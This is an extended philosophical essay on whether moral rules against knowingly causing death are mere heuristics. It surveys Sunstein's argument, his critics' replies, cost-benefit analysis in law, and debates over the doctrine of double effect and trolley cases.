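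Sunstein had two replies. First, the participants would have to be extraordinarily altruistic to double their own risk of death in order to protect other people's trust. Second, the defence is circular, because airbag deaths do this special damage only if people already have a special horror of them. The second reply seems right, but a feeling can matter even without further justification. Someone who is terrified of flying has a reason to take the train, even though the train is no safer. But it is hard to believe that a horror of airbag deaths justifies doubling the risk of death.

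Later experiments made the defence harder to sustain. *Safety First?* (Gershoff and Koehler, 2011) reports five studies of how emotion affects these choices. More people chose the safer product when they saw positive imagery or a visual display of the risks, which fits Sunstein's view that an emotional reaction was distorting the choice. The aversion also weakened when participants chose for somebody else. If they had been trying to protect public trust, it should not have mattered whose car it was. This result contradicted Sunstein too, because he had expected people to choose in much the same way for friends and relatives as for themselves.

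Aversion to betrayal by other people is common and may be useful. *Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) found that people in six countries were less willing to take a risk when the outcome depended on another person than when it depended on chance. *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion* (Aimone and Houser, 2011) found in laboratory experiments that groups with betrayal-averse members achieved more reciprocity and more profitable exchange. Knowing that others hate betrayal gives people a reason to behave well, but it can't change how an airbag behaves. People who feel betrayed by an airbag may therefore be applying a useful social rule to the wrong kind of thing. The rule might still do some good, however, if customers' feelings led manufacturers to build safer airbags.

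### Profit, rules and sacred values

Other commentators thought that Sunstein had misunderstood why people condemn the car company. The philosopher Paul Weirich doubted that people think of the company as knowingly causing deaths on the highway. In his view, they weigh several considerations and object to the company's *profiting* from a disregard for life.

Sunstein replied that Weirich had no evidence for this, which was true, though Sunstein had little evidence about people's reasoning either. He also thought people were unlikely to settle hard questions about price and safety by announcing that companies should not profit from disregarding life. If they did, he said, they would just be using a different rule of thumb.

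Viscusi's results give Weirich some support. Participants were more lenient when the company explained that it had spent money on other changes that might save more lives, as we would expect if they were worried about disregard for life. But Weirich's account does not easily explain the $10 million award, since a company that values each life at $3 million shows more regard for life than one that uses $800,000.

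The psychologist Ilana Ritov questioned whether people were using a heuristic. She reserved the term for judgments people make without deliberation, and contrasted these with deontological rules, which people hold consciously even if the rules began as emotional reactions. People who punish a company for its cost-benefit analysis may be applying the rule "do not trade human life for money."

Ritov's rule differs from the one Sunstein proposed. A company might install an airbag knowing that it will kill a few people, because it will save many more. The company would knowingly cause deaths, but it would not be trading lives for money. Someone who followed Ritov's rule could approve of the airbag and still condemn a company that left out a safety device to save money.

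In reply, Sunstein argued that many apparent deontological rules are really rules of thumb. He pointed to experiments by Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner in which people relaxed their supposedly absolute values once the experimenters drew attention to the trade-offs. These results are good evidence that people overstate such values when they first describe them, but not that they hold them unthinkingly. Someone can give up an absolute ban on trading lives for money and still believe, after reflection, that such trades need a very good reason. Viscusi's survey recorded people's decisions, which are not enough to tell whether they decided by reflex or on principle.

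Philip Tetlock, another psychologist, argued that heuristics only partly explain why people refuse to weigh lives against money. People who refuse are also defending a sacred value and showing what kind of people they are. In his view, decent people do not even consider raising profits by killing a few customers, and anyone who does loses standing in the community.

In experiments that Tetlock and his colleagues published in 2000, participants judged a hospital administrator who could either pay for a child's expensive transplant or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. They thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even if he chose to save the child. But when he had to choose which of two children to save, they thought better of him for taking a long time. So people object to careful thought about whether a life is worth the money, but not to careful thought about who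 will live. This may be why Viscusi's participants fined a company $3 million when one of its engineers had done an analysis that the company never used.

Sunstein doubted there was a sharp line between sacred values and heuristics, since a taboo, like a heuristic, saves people the trouble of working out what to do. He noted that Tetlock's pilot studies had found people fairly flexible. Most participants at first agreed with arguments against biotechnology, but their opposition to genetically designed babies declined when they imagined China using the technology to raise its average IQ to 165.

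Tetlock also complained that the list of heuristics was endless, with nearly one for every judgment that needed explaining. This is a serious problem for Sunstein, because the rules explain very little if he can propose a new one whenever people's judgments differ from his own. A proper test of the cold-heart heuristic would vary what the company knew while keeping its profits, safety record and dollar figures the same, which Viscusi's experiment did not do.

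### Why the psychology does not settle the dispute

Suppose someone ran such an experiment and found that people condemned the company only because it knew about the deaths. This would show why they condemned it, but not whether they were right to do so. Courts routinely treat a person who knew of a danger as more blameworthy than one who did not, and few people think the courts are confused. Whether the rule against knowingly causing death is a mistake is a moral question.

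Viscusi describes his participants' decisions as a failure, but he assumes that punitive damages should encourage companies to provide an efficient level of safety. A juror who thinks damages should give a company what it deserves has no reason to accept that standard.

The results could also mean that the participants were too lenient with the company that made no analysis. It sold a car that it thought might be dangerous, and its failure to try to find out how many people would die hardly seems a good reason for a smaller fine.

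Punishing companies for counting deaths may also encourage them not to look for risks. In 2014 General Motors recalled cars with a faulty ignition switch that had caused thirteen documented deaths. Viscusi found no mention of any safety study in the company's 315-page report on the affair, and the company had told its staff to avoid the word "defect". He thinks General Motors had probably learned from earlier verdicts that analysing risks was dangerous. This is plausible, though he has no direct evidence for it. He proposes that courts should stop plaintiffs from using a company's analysis against it if the company followed the government's methods and the analysis showed that the precaution was not worth its cost. If such punishment leads to more deaths, that is a strong argument for protecting the analysis in some way. But a court could do so and still think the company was wrong to accept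 the deaths.

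## Whether the rule against knowingly causing death can be called a mistake

Sunstein borrows an example from Kahneman and the psychologist Amos Tversky. When asked how many words in four pages of a novel end in "ing" and how many have "n" as their second-to-last letter, most people give a higher number for the first. That has to be wrong, because every word that ends in "ing" has "n" as its second-to-last letter. Anyone who makes this mistake can see it as soon as somebody points it out.

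A juror who condemns the car company can't be corrected in the same way. Suppose she thinks that a company should never let four customers die to save $100 million. The company's lawyer could explain that $25 million per life is far more than people usually pay for safety, and she could accept every figure and still condemn the company without making an error of fact or logic. To call her judgment a mistake, Sunstein needs a moral standard that she may not share. He concedes that this makes moral errors much harder to demonstrate.

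### A modest standard

One possible standard is utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most total well-being. A utilitarian could say that the rule against knowingly causing death usually increases well-being and is mistaken whenever it does not. John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick thought of much of ordinary morality this way.

Sunstein avoids relying on utilitarianism because too many people reject it. Some object, for example, that a larger gain to people at the top may not justify a moderate loss to people at the bottom. Critics could also turn his argument around and say that utilitarianism is itself a rule of thumb that usually gives good answers but sometimes terrible ones.

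Weak consequentialism holds only that the consequences of law count for something. Someone who accepts it can include violations of rights among the bad consequences, as the economist Amartya Sen does, and give them great weight. Sunstein hopes that nearly everyone can accept weak consequentialism, except deontologists who think consequences do not matter at all.

Some errors can be shown without a moral standard. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. Most preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 to a gamble on saving everyone. But when the same programmes were described by the number of deaths, most preferred the gamble to letting 400 people die for certain. Condemning Company A while excusing Company B may be a similar inconsistency, at least if the risks are independent and well understood. But Sunstein still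 needs his benchmark to say that the harsh judgment is the one to give up.

### Adler's objection

Matthew Adler, a legal scholar who defends cost-benefit analysis, argued in his commentary that weak consequentialism could mean either that consequences are morally relevant, even if other considerations always come first, or that they can override other considerations in a significant range of cases.

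The juror could easily accept the first version. She might believe that nobody may knowingly cause a death to save money, and that costs matter only in choosing between options that satisfy this rule. Philosophers call this ordering lexical because it works like a dictionary, which sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match. She would agree that consequences count and condemn the car company without contradicting herself.

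If Sunstein means the second version, he can say that $100 million might outweigh four deaths and that the juror may be mistaken. But then she and many other people have every reason to reject his standard, and it is no longer the neutral starting point he wanted. Adler points out that Sunstein defines weak consequentialism in the first way, but his examples of moral error depend on the second.

Adler also distinguishes errors within a theory from errors across theories. A deontologist who believes that only intended killing is absolutely forbidden makes a mistake by her own standards if she condemns a highway agency as soon as she hears its forecast of deaths. Adler agrees that such errors can occur under any plausible moral theory. Sunstein makes the much stronger claim that certain judgments are errors under a wide range of theories, and Adler thinks he underestimates how much the theories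 differ.

Adler does not conclude that the juror is right. He thinks Sunstein should openly adopt and defend the more controversial standard, since a controversial view may still be correct. Officials have to act on some moral theory, or divide their confidence among several, even if the public never agrees. An agency that uses cost-benefit analysis can count public anger as a cost, because anger makes people unhappy and can make a policy harder to carry out. But that cost may be smaller than the policy's benefits.

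Adler's objection weakens Sunstein's defence of the car company more than it weakens his argument about highways. Anyone who supports new roads already accepts that some benefits can outweigh foreseeable deaths, but need not count a manufacturer's savings among those benefits.

### Whether people would change their minds

In his reply, Sunstein conceded that many of his examples fail if weak consequentialism is very weak, and that Adler might be right. But he had a hunch that people who were not "extremely stubborn" would agree, after reflection, that their intuitions were mistaken by their own standards.

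The psychologists David Pizarro and Eric Uhlmann had proposed a similar test, by which a moral judgment is an error if the person who made it would regard the influences on it as irrational. But people can differ about which influences are irrational. Pizarro and Uhlmann describe a study in which managers judged an employee who failed to post a package on time. Both liberal and conservative managers judged him more harshly if the consequences were severe. When the researchers asked them to consider how they would have reacted to mild consequences, the liberals reduced the punishment, but the conservatives thought the consequences should count. By this test, only the liberals had made a mistake. Jurors who condemn the car company might divide in the same way.

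The psychologist Jonathan Haidt gave another reason to doubt that people would revise their views. He had interviewed several hundred people about taboo violations, such as safe and consensual sex between an adult brother and sister. He had never heard anyone say they were mistaken to feel strongly that an act was wrong. People usually struggled to find a new reason for their original judgment.

Sunstein thought this was too pessimistic. He pointed out that tradable pollution permits had once offended many people but had since won support from both American parties. That shows moral resistance to a policy can weaken, though politicians may simply have liked the savings. Baron and Leshner's experiments, in which people relaxed their absolute values after considering trade-offs, are more direct evidence for his hunch.

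Sunstein also says that people's refusal to feel embarrassed by a judgment does not prove that the judgment is right. This is true, but it weakens his appeal to reflection. If he treats a change of mind as evidence of error and a refusal to change as stubbornness, he will find support for his view whatever people decide.

### Baron and Singer defend utilitarianism

Jonathan Baron, the psychologist who ran those experiments with Leshner, thought Sunstein had been too cautious. In his view, a standard for criticising intuitions cannot itself depend on intuition or general agreement, so the fact that many people reject utilitarianism is no argument against it until one has examined their reasons.

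Baron thought some of those reasons were confused. He and the psychologist Joshua Greene had asked people to rate the utility of various goods and then to evaluate distributions of utility itself. People treated utility somewhat like money, as if an extra unit were worth less to someone who already had a lot. This makes sense for money, because a thousand dollars usually helps a poor person more than a rich one, but a unit of utility already measures how much someone benefits. Baron concluded that people were wrongly applying a sensible idea about money to utility. Some of them may have been, but a person can understand the units and still think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off.

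Baron also suggested telling people who could not agree on a theory that *if* they care about consequences, certain rules will make the consequences worse. This is useful to a highway agency that wants to save as many lives as it can with its budget, but it gives the juror no reason to change her mind if she objects to the company's conduct for reasons other than its consequences.

The philosopher Peter Singer thought Sunstein's findings favoured utilitarians more than Sunstein admitted. Opponents of utilitarianism often describe a case in which it seems to require something appalling, such as a sheriff framing an innocent man to stop a mob from killing half a dozen others. Most people feel this would be wrong, and critics conclude that utilitarianism must be false. But if the feeling comes from a rule of thumb that works badly in such a strange situation, it is poor evidence against the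 theory.

Singer was also attacking reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls, in which one adjusts general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. Singer objected that moral intuitions are not like scientific data, which a theory has to explain. Some may be left over from a religion people no longer believe in. *Heuristics, Biases, and Philosophy* makes a similar comparison with mathematics, which nobody would try to build on untrained intuitions about probability.

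Mathematicians, however, can replace their intuitions with proofs, and moral philosophers have nothing comparable. Singer answers that people should work out what they ultimately value and separate those values from the intuitions that merely help to promote them. This is hard because a ban on knowingly causing death could belong in either group. His argument is also less persuasive about highways than about the sheriff, because roads are familiar and people have had plenty of time to consider them.

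Sunstein agreed that strange cases are weaker evidence against utilitarianism than they seem. But he did not want to abandon reflective equilibrium, because it already allows people to revise even their firmest beliefs.

### Rules of thumb and principles

Barbara Fried, a legal scholar, asked how anyone could tell a moral rule of thumb from a moral principle. When someone estimates the number of words ending in "ing", the aim is obviously to get the number right, and thinking of examples is only a means. But if someone says that a company should never make a product that will foreseeably kill ten people, they might mean it as a rough guide to saving lives, or they might believe in it for its own sake.

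As Fried understands him, Sunstein treats an intuition as a principle only if it fits, on reflection, with the person's other principles. She thinks this is too demanding. Her example is Baby Jessica, a child whose rescue from a well the country watched on television. Society will spend millions of dollars on such a rescue, but Fried expects almost everyone to refuse to spend a tenth as much on safety measures that would save a hundred lives. These attitudes are hard to reconcile, but Fried does not think the desire to rescue the child can be dismissed as a mistake about how to save the most lives. She cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's suggestion that it may be dehumanising to stand by when a costly effort could save someone.

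She also thought that demanding coherence favoured theories that measure everything by its effect on well-being, because principles fit together more easily if every value can be traded against every other and it does not matter whose life is at stake. She proposed asking only whether a person still held the principle as an end in itself after examining it alongside their other principles. Sunstein replied that deontologists such as Rawls can also be coherent, and that he could identify many errors with a less demanding test.

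Fried's test is fairer to the juror, but it does not protect a ban on knowingly causing death that allows no exceptions. Someone could hold the ban for its own sake and then realise that it would require her to oppose every new road. She might keep a narrower principle, perhaps that a company may not trade its customers' lives for profit. She would then have corrected her principle without ever having used it as a rule of thumb.

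The psychologists Karen Bartsch and Jennifer Cole Wright also doubted that heuristics and principles differ much. They compared "punish, and do not reward, betrayals of trust", which Sunstein calls a heuristic, with "do not knowingly cause human death", which they call a principle. Both are short and general, and apply regardless of the details of a case. "Maximize utility" has the same fault, so replacing the ban on knowingly causing death with a simple rule to maximise net benefits would not solve the problem.

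They suggested that moral maturity might be more like expertise. A chess master can play well with five or ten seconds a move, and an experienced person might similarly see what a situation requires without consulting a rule. Sunstein agreed that good intuitions can protect people from monstrous principles, such as those of Nazism. But chess players learn quickly whether their moves were good. An official who licenses a coal plant may never learn who died from the soot, and so has little chance to develop such skill.

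The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thought that Sunstein had separated intuition from reflection too sharply. Following John Dewey, she argued that deliberation starts from intuitions, which people can revise as they learn more. If people judge badly, the fault may lie in the setting rather than the intuition. A juror decides only how blameworthy the defendant is and what punishment it deserves, and usually lacks the information to predict how a verdict will affect prices, jobs or the safety of other products. Legislatures and agencies can investigate such effects and hear from the people concerned.

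On Anderson's account, an official would be right to feel troubled by the sixty deaths forecast for a new road. The feeling would be a reason to look for a safer design and to ask whether the road was worth building at all. The official would make a mistake only by letting the feeling end the discussion. Sunstein said he agreed with her about the proper place of heuristics. If so, he objects to treating the rule against knowingly causing death as conclusive, but not to giving it great weight.

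### When a firm rule works better

A rule can be worth following without exception even if it is sometimes wrong, because people who judge case by case also make mistakes, especially when they stand to profit. Suppose a factory owner considers a hundred projects that he knows will kill somebody, and the benefits would justify the deaths in only five. If he refuses them all, he will be wrong five times. If he judges case by case, he may recognise the five good projects but also persuade himself to approve a tenth of the other ninety-five. He will then be wrong nine or ten times, and each time people will die without sufficient reason.

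Sunstein accepts this defence of simple rules and claims only that they lead to real errors. The factory owner's rule gives the wrong answer in five cases, even if it is the best rule for him.

Some philosophers would not call even those five refusals wrong. According to rule consequentialism, an act is right if it follows the rule that would have the best consequences. If the best rule for factory owners is a complete ban, an owner who obeys it acts rightly every time.

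But the best rule for a factory owner may be a bad rule for a regulator. Suppose a highway agency considers a hundred roads, all of which will foreseeably cause deaths, and sixty are justified. If it refuses them all, it will be wrong sixty times. If it instead judges each road, but has the owner's weakness and approves a tenth of the forty bad ones, it will be wrong four times. Each mistaken approval would have to be fifteen times as bad as a mistaken refusal for refusing every road to do equally well. These numbers are invented, but private individuals hardly ever have a good reason to do something they know will kill people, whereas highway agencies face this choice all the time.

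*Heuristics, Biases, and Philosophy* likewise describes such heuristics as suited to social interaction but not to "broad-scale social planning". Baron adds that the best examples of people doing worse by trying to maximise utility come mostly from personal life. He thinks that in public policy, trying harder to bring about good consequences will usually succeed.

Regulators don't pocket the money saved by leaving out a crash barrier, but they may want to please a minister or open a road before an election. Their analysis may also be incomplete. Bennis, Medin and Bartels discuss this problem as "closed-world assumptions" in *Perspectives on the Ecology of Decision Modes*. An analyst who compares the listed costs and benefits assumes that nothing important is missing from the list. A forecast for a new road might count crashes and time saved but leave out the extra traffic the road will attract.

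These are good reasons to limit a regulator's discretion, but the law could do that without banning all foreseeable deaths. It could require the agency to publish its forecast of deaths, submit it to outside reviewers and explain why it rejected safer designs. An official could follow these rules without exception and still approve a road that is expected to cause deaths.

A car company falls between the factory owner and the regulator. It makes decisions that affect millions of people, and it has the resources for a careful analysis. But it keeps the money it saves, so there is more reason to distrust its judgment that a precaution is too expensive. A firm rule might therefore be justified for the company even if it would be disastrous for the highway agency. The rule would have to be narrower than a ban on foreseeable deaths, because that ban would prevent anyone from selling cars.

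### From one rule to the whole of deontology

In the 2013 draft of *Is Deontology a Heuristic?*, Sunstein turned from single rules to deontology as a whole. He reviewed experiments that seem to link deontological judgments with quick, emotional reactions and consequentialist judgments with slower thought.

In one line of research, people made moral judgments while doing another demanding mental task. The task interfered with utilitarian judgments but not deontological ones. In another experiment, some participants first answered questions designed to make them distrust their intuitions. One question was about a bat and a ball that together cost $1.10, where the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people say ten. Participants also read about a submarine captain who could save his crew's oxygen only by shooting a man who was already dying. Those who had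 answered the questions first were more likely to find the shooting acceptable.

Sunstein calls this evidence preliminary. He cites a study suggesting that deontological judgments can take longer than consequentialist ones, and he notes that there is little evidence from different cultures. The experiments also cover only a small part of what deontologists believe. None of the experiments he describes involves a government that permits a useful activity knowing that it will cause some deaths.

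Sunstein also explains why better evidence would not be enough. A quick, emotional moral judgment may still be right. Fear is an emotion, for example, and frightened people are often in danger. He imagines two new species, the emotional Kantians, who are deontologists, and the highly intelligent Benthamites, who are consequentialists. The Benthamites have written many impressive defences of their view, while the Kantians have written nothing. Then one Benthamite writes a powerful essay arguing that the Kantians are right. Her readers would have to assess her argument, and brain scans would not help them do so. Sunstein concludes that showing deontology to be a mere heuristic requires "a moral argument".

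Greene, who conducted several of these experiments, goes further. He suspects that deontological philosophy is largely an attempt to rationalise emotional reactions. He accepts that it could still be correct, but thinks this would require a strange set of coincidences, in which careful reasoning happened to support the judgments people had already reached through emotion.

The agreement between emotion and argument in ordinary cases may not be much of a coincidence. People might recoil from knowingly killing others because they have learned, over a long time, that it is nearly always wrong. Sunstein himself says that automatic judgments usually turn out as they do for a reason. But this explanation gives the emotion less support in situations where that experience is no guide.

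The philosopher Frances Kamm, whom Sunstein quotes, says that anyone who treats activity in a particular part of the brain as a sign that a moral answer is correct needs an independent argument that this part of the brain gives the right answers. Another philosopher, Selim Berker, suggests that there might be reason to distrust a moral intuition if the same part of the brain became active whenever people had that intuition and whenever they made an obvious mistake in mathematics. The experiments on the bat and ball and on mental effort provide much weaker evidence than that.

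Sunstein thinks that psychology can lead people to re-examine their judgments. In one study, some participants judged a drug company that sharply raised the price of a cancer drug, while others judged a company that sold the rights to the drug to a smaller firm, knowing that the firm would sharply raise the price. The second group was much less harsh. The difference disappeared when people saw both cases together, apparently because they decided that it should not matter whether the company caused the harm directly.

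But he adds that even this would not prove their new judgment correct, because reflection sometimes makes people's answers worse. That weakens his earlier reply to Adler, which relied on what people would say after reflecting. In 2005 he also wrote that he thought it impossible to vindicate, in principle, the widespread dislike of balancing costs against benefits. Sunstein (2014), in *How Do We Know What's Moral?*, was more cautious, and called it "a legitimate question" whether the work of Kahneman and Tversky might lead people to reconsider their moral intuitions.

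## Whether it matters that the deaths are not intended

One moral argument for accepting some foreseeable deaths is centuries older than cost-benefit analysis. Augustine thought that a private person should not kill even in self-defence. Thomas Aquinas disagreed, writing that an act can have two effects. Someone who fends off an attacker can intend only to save his own life, even if the attacker dies. Later Catholic writers developed this into the doctrine of double effect, according to which people may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even when it would be wrong to intend it.

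Sunstein does not mention the doctrine of double effect when he defends highways and power plants. But he limits his exception to deaths that are an "unintended byproduct" of a desirable activity, and the doctrine is the obvious theory to support that limit.

### Four conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes a standard version from 1949 by Joseph Mangan. Someone may do a thing that he foresees will have both a good and a bad effect if:

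1. the act in itself is good or at least morally neutral;
2. he intends the good effect and not the bad one;
3. the bad effect is not his means of producing the good one;
4. he has a serious enough reason for permitting the bad effect.

The agency building the thirty-mile highway expects two deaths a year. It meets the first condition because building a road is at worst a neutral act. It meets the second because it wants people and goods to travel faster, and would be glad if nobody crashed. It meets the third because drivers save time by using the road, not through the deaths. To meet the fourth, the agency has to show that the time saved, the trade and the faster ambulances are a good enough reason to accept two deaths a year.

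Suppose an agency is deciding whether to license a coal plant whose soot will kill ten people. The first condition is harder to apply to this case, because someone might say that sending soot into people's lungs without their consent is already wrong, whatever the company intends. Double effect cannot settle this, because it relies on the rest of morality to identify the acts that are wrong in themselves. If the act is generating electricity and the soot is one of its effects, the company meets the first condition, and so does the agency that licenses it. Neither wants anyone to die, and the deaths don't help to produce the electricity, since the plant would run just as well if the soot were harmless. The company may save money by leaving out a filter, but it would save the same amount if nobody died. So the licence, like the road, depends on the fourth condition.

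### A good enough reason

The licence could be much worse even if everyone's intentions stayed the same. Suppose a $5 million filter would prevent six of the ten deaths, and the agency lets the company leave it out. Or suppose the plant powers a single illuminated billboard instead of a city. In both cases the deaths are still neither intended nor a means to anything, but the licence is indefensible.

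Defenders of double effect accept that people should avoid causing even unintended harm when they can. The version in the *New Catholic Encyclopedia* requires people to avoid the bad effect if they can achieve the good one without it. The philosopher Michael Walzer argues that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept some risk or loss themselves to reduce it. Sunstein says only that extra safety measures would make sense, while Walzer considers them a duty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine cannot excuse himself by saying that he only meant to relieve the pain.

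But the fourth condition, which requires a proportionate reason, does not settle how many deaths a faster journey is worth. Peter Cataldo, who has written on the history of the doctrine, reports that the Catholic tradition also considers how certain the harm is and how strong a duty the agent has to prevent it. Both considerations count against a government, which can forecast road deaths with confidence and is supposed to protect the public. Critics such as the philosopher Alison McIntyre argue that once somebody explains why a particular harm is justified, double effect adds nothing to the explanation.

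This is nearly right for highways and power plants, because almost every public project meets the conditions about intention, so those conditions cannot separate the good projects from the bad. They matter when a government proposes to kill people for a purpose. For example, a health ministry might secretly kill two healthy patients a year and use their organs to save ten others. The deaths would be relatively few, and transplant surgery is generally desirable. The requirement that the deaths be unintended is the only one of Sunstein's conditions that clearly rules this out.

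### The trolley and the footbridge

Elsewhere in his 2005 article, however, Sunstein seems to reject the distinction he needs. He discusses two cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the trolley problem, you can throw a switch that sends it onto another track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge problem, the only way to save the five is to throw a stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people would divert the trolley but would not throw the stranger off the bridge.

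As Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2016), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, point out, a common explanation is that the death on the side track is incidental, whereas the death at the footbridge is intended. Sunstein says that there is no difference in principle between the cases. In his view, people are following a rule against throwing innocent people to their deaths, which is an excellent rule but misfires in this invented situation. (He adds, confusingly, that "as a matter of principle" throwing a person is worse than throwing a switch. He probably means that it is usually worse, and Sunstein left the sentence out when he repeated the argument in 2013.)

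The 2013 draft adds evidence from neuroscience. Brain areas associated with emotion were more active when people considered the footbridge than the switch. Patients with damage to a region involved in compassion, shame and guilt were unusually likely to approve of pushing someone off a bridge. So emotion seems to be part of why most people refuse. But the experiments do not show whether people are reacting to the use of the stranger as a means or just to the physical act of pushing him.

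The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson devised a trolley case in which the side track loops back towards the five, so the trolley will kill them from the other side unless it hits the one person and stops. You only have to throw a switch, but your plan depends on the trolley hitting him. T. M. Scanlon discusses this case in his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility* and finds that turning the trolley still seems permissible. If so, the difference between a means and a side effect does not explain why pushing someone off the footbridge seems wrong, at least not alone. Frances Kamm has questioned whether you intend the collision in the loop case merely because you would not turn the trolley without it.

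If causing a death as a means is no worse than causing one as a side effect, it is unclear why Sunstein asks for an *unintended* by-product. If it is worse, he has overlooked a difference in principle between the switch and footbridge cases.

### Mikhail's diagrams

John Mikhail, a legal scholar at Georgetown, defended people's reactions to the two cases in his commentary on Sunstein's article. He thought Sunstein had tried to explain moral errors without first explaining how moral judgment works when it goes right. He took linguists as his model, because they look for rules that speakers follow without being able to state them.

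Mikhail drew each case as a tree, with the agent's goal at the top and the steps towards it below. In the footbridge case, the agent saves the five by first wronging the stranger in several ways, so these wrongs lie on the main line of the tree. In the trolley problem, the main line runs from throwing the switch to turning the trolley to saving the five. The man's death is on a side branch because it comes later and contributes nothing to the rescue.

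Ordinary phrases follow the same structure. We can say that the agent threw the switch in order to turn the trolley, but not in order to kill the man. Similarly, the highway agency built the road in order to shorten journeys, not in order to kill two people a year. Road deaths therefore belong on a side branch, like the death on the side track, and Mikhail's theory fits the fact that most people accept highways. The theory is less helpful in explaining why people condemn the car company, as Sunstein says they do. The four deaths the company foresees are also a side effect, so people must be objecting to something else, perhaps the company's reason for accepting them.

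Mikhail thought these intuitions deserved respect. He said that demographically diverse groups share them, and so do young children. He also doubted that the laws of war were just the product of heuristics. Those laws forbid attacks aimed at civilians but allow proportionate harm to civilians as a side effect of attacking a military target.

Sunstein replied that people were unlikely to construct such elaborate representations spontaneously. This is not a strong objection, since people follow elaborate rules of grammar whenever they speak. His stronger objection was that Mikhail had given no reason to trust people's reactions to "weird dilemmas never encountered in ordinary life". Even a perfect description of how people judge the footbridge case would not show that they judge it correctly. But the laws of war are harder to dismiss, because armies do choose between bombing a munitions factory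 and terrorising the town next to it.

### What counts as intended

It is also hard to say what an agent intends. The dentist was said not to intend the pain because his plan would still work without it. By the same test, the man who throws the stranger off the bridge does not intend the death. He needs a heavy body to stop the trolley, but his plan would still work if the stranger survived. Double effect then no longer distinguishes the footbridge case from the switch case.

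Philosophers call this the closeness problem. As Stuchlik (2021) explains it in *The Closeness Problem*, intentions are so fine-grained that an agent hardly ever has to intend the harm itself. Defenders of double effect need a way to identify effects that are too close to the harm for the agent to disown, but they have not agreed on one.

In *What have I done?*, Chappell (2013) proposes relying on our ordinary shared understanding of what counts as doing a given action. We would not take seriously a man who said he had thrown somebody in front of a trolley without intending any harm. This is sensible, but ordinary descriptions may already contain a moral verdict. Joshua Knobe has shown that people are more likely to call a result intentional if they disapprove of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with someone who turns the trolley towards a workman to spare a rare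 wildflower. Many of us would say that the person who turned the trolley intended the death, though it contributes no more to his plan than it would if he were saving five people. For the same reason, someone who detests coal might say that a power company kills on purpose.

Warren Quinn suggested asking instead whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something that serves his purpose, and whether the harm comes from that involvement. In the footbridge case the answer is yes, but for the coal plant it is no, because the company would do just as well if nobody lived downwind.

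Quinn's definition, surprisingly, seems to put two of Sunstein's other examples in the same category as the man on the bridge. A tobacco company may sincerely regret its customers' deaths, but it needs those customers to smoke, and smoking kills them. A highway agency similarly wants people to drive on its road, and driving kills some of them. Quinn would not automatically forbid either activity, because he thinks harm of this kind only needs a greater benefit to justify it. The highway may well provide that benefit, partly because the drivers themselves gain from the road, but cigarettes are again the weaker example.

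### Two owners

Imagine two identical coal plants. Each supplies a city, has the best available filters and will kill ten people who live downwind. Each owner knows who the ten are. The first runs the plant to sell electricity and is sorry about the deaths. The second hates his ten neighbours and runs the plant to kill them.

The second owner's reason for running the plant matters. An owner who ran it for the money and was privately pleased about the deaths would have a nasty wish but would not intend to kill anyone.

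| View | The two acts | The two owners |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Both right or both wrong, depending on the consequences | The second is more dangerous, because he is likely to do further harm |
| Traditional double effect | The first is permissible if the harm is as small as possible and the reason good enough; the second is wrong whatever the benefits | The second intends to kill ten people; the first may be blameless |
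| Thomson and Scanlon | Both permissible or both impermissible, depending on whether the need for electricity justifies the deaths | The second has a grave moral fault |

Sunstein's exception covers the first plant, if ten deaths are few enough, but not the second. He gives no reason for treating them differently.

Thomson thought it absurd to make the permissibility of an act depend on the agent's intention. Cavanaugh (2016), in *Anscombe, Thomson, and Double Effect*, quotes her example of a dying patient who desperately wants a drug that will end his pain and also kill him. The only available doctor would inject it out of revenge. According to double effect, she may not inject it, and the patient must go on suffering. Thomson replied, "That cannot be right." In her view, the doctor's motive reflects badly on her but does not make the injection impermissible.

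Scanlon gives an example from war. A commander asks the prime minister to approve a raid that will destroy a munitions plant, kill some civilians and probably weaken public support for the war. It would be strange for the prime minister to reply that approval depends on whether the commander intends the civilians' deaths. A regulator considering the two coal plants is in much the same position. She would ask about filters and emissions, and it would be odd for her to ask how the owner feels about his neighbours.

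Scanlon also tries to explain why intention seems to matter. Suppose a hospital has a drug that could save one patient. If sharing the dose would save five others with the same disease, the doctors may give it to them and let the one die. But if the five need organs, the doctors may not withhold the drug so that he dies and they can use his organs. Scanlon thinks withholding it would be wrong because the doctors have a duty to treat him, rather than because they would be intending his death. Other people's need for the drug can cancel that duty, but their need for organs does not. We use the same moral principles to decide what to do and, afterwards, to criticise how someone decided. In his view, this makes it easy to mistake a flaw in the agent's reasoning for the feature that made the act wrong. He leaves open whether intention might matter in other cases.

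If he is right, the second owner makes a monstrous error in counting his neighbours' deaths as a reason to run the plant. But if the city's need for power is a sufficient reason to run it, that need is still a sufficient reason when the owner acts for a different one. Scanlon separates an act's meaning, its permissibility and the blame it deserves. Wołk (2025), in *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, considers this approach a viable alternative to double effect, but allows that Scanlon may have overlooked the doctrine's usefulness in some dilemmas.

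### Replies on behalf of intention

Cavanaugh answers that Thomson's vengeful doctor has put herself in a moral dilemma. Relieving pain is an essential part of her job, but she no longer intends to relieve this patient's. If the patient suffers because she cannot act rightly, the fault is hers and not the doctrine's. A defender of double effect could say the same about the second owner, who can escape his dilemma more easily than she can, by selling the plant, and the city will keep its electricity.

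But suppose he sells it to a decent buyer who changes nothing, and the same smoke kills the same ten people. They would have little reason to care that the sale had turned a wrongful act into a permissible one, though some might think that being killed intentionally is an additional injury.

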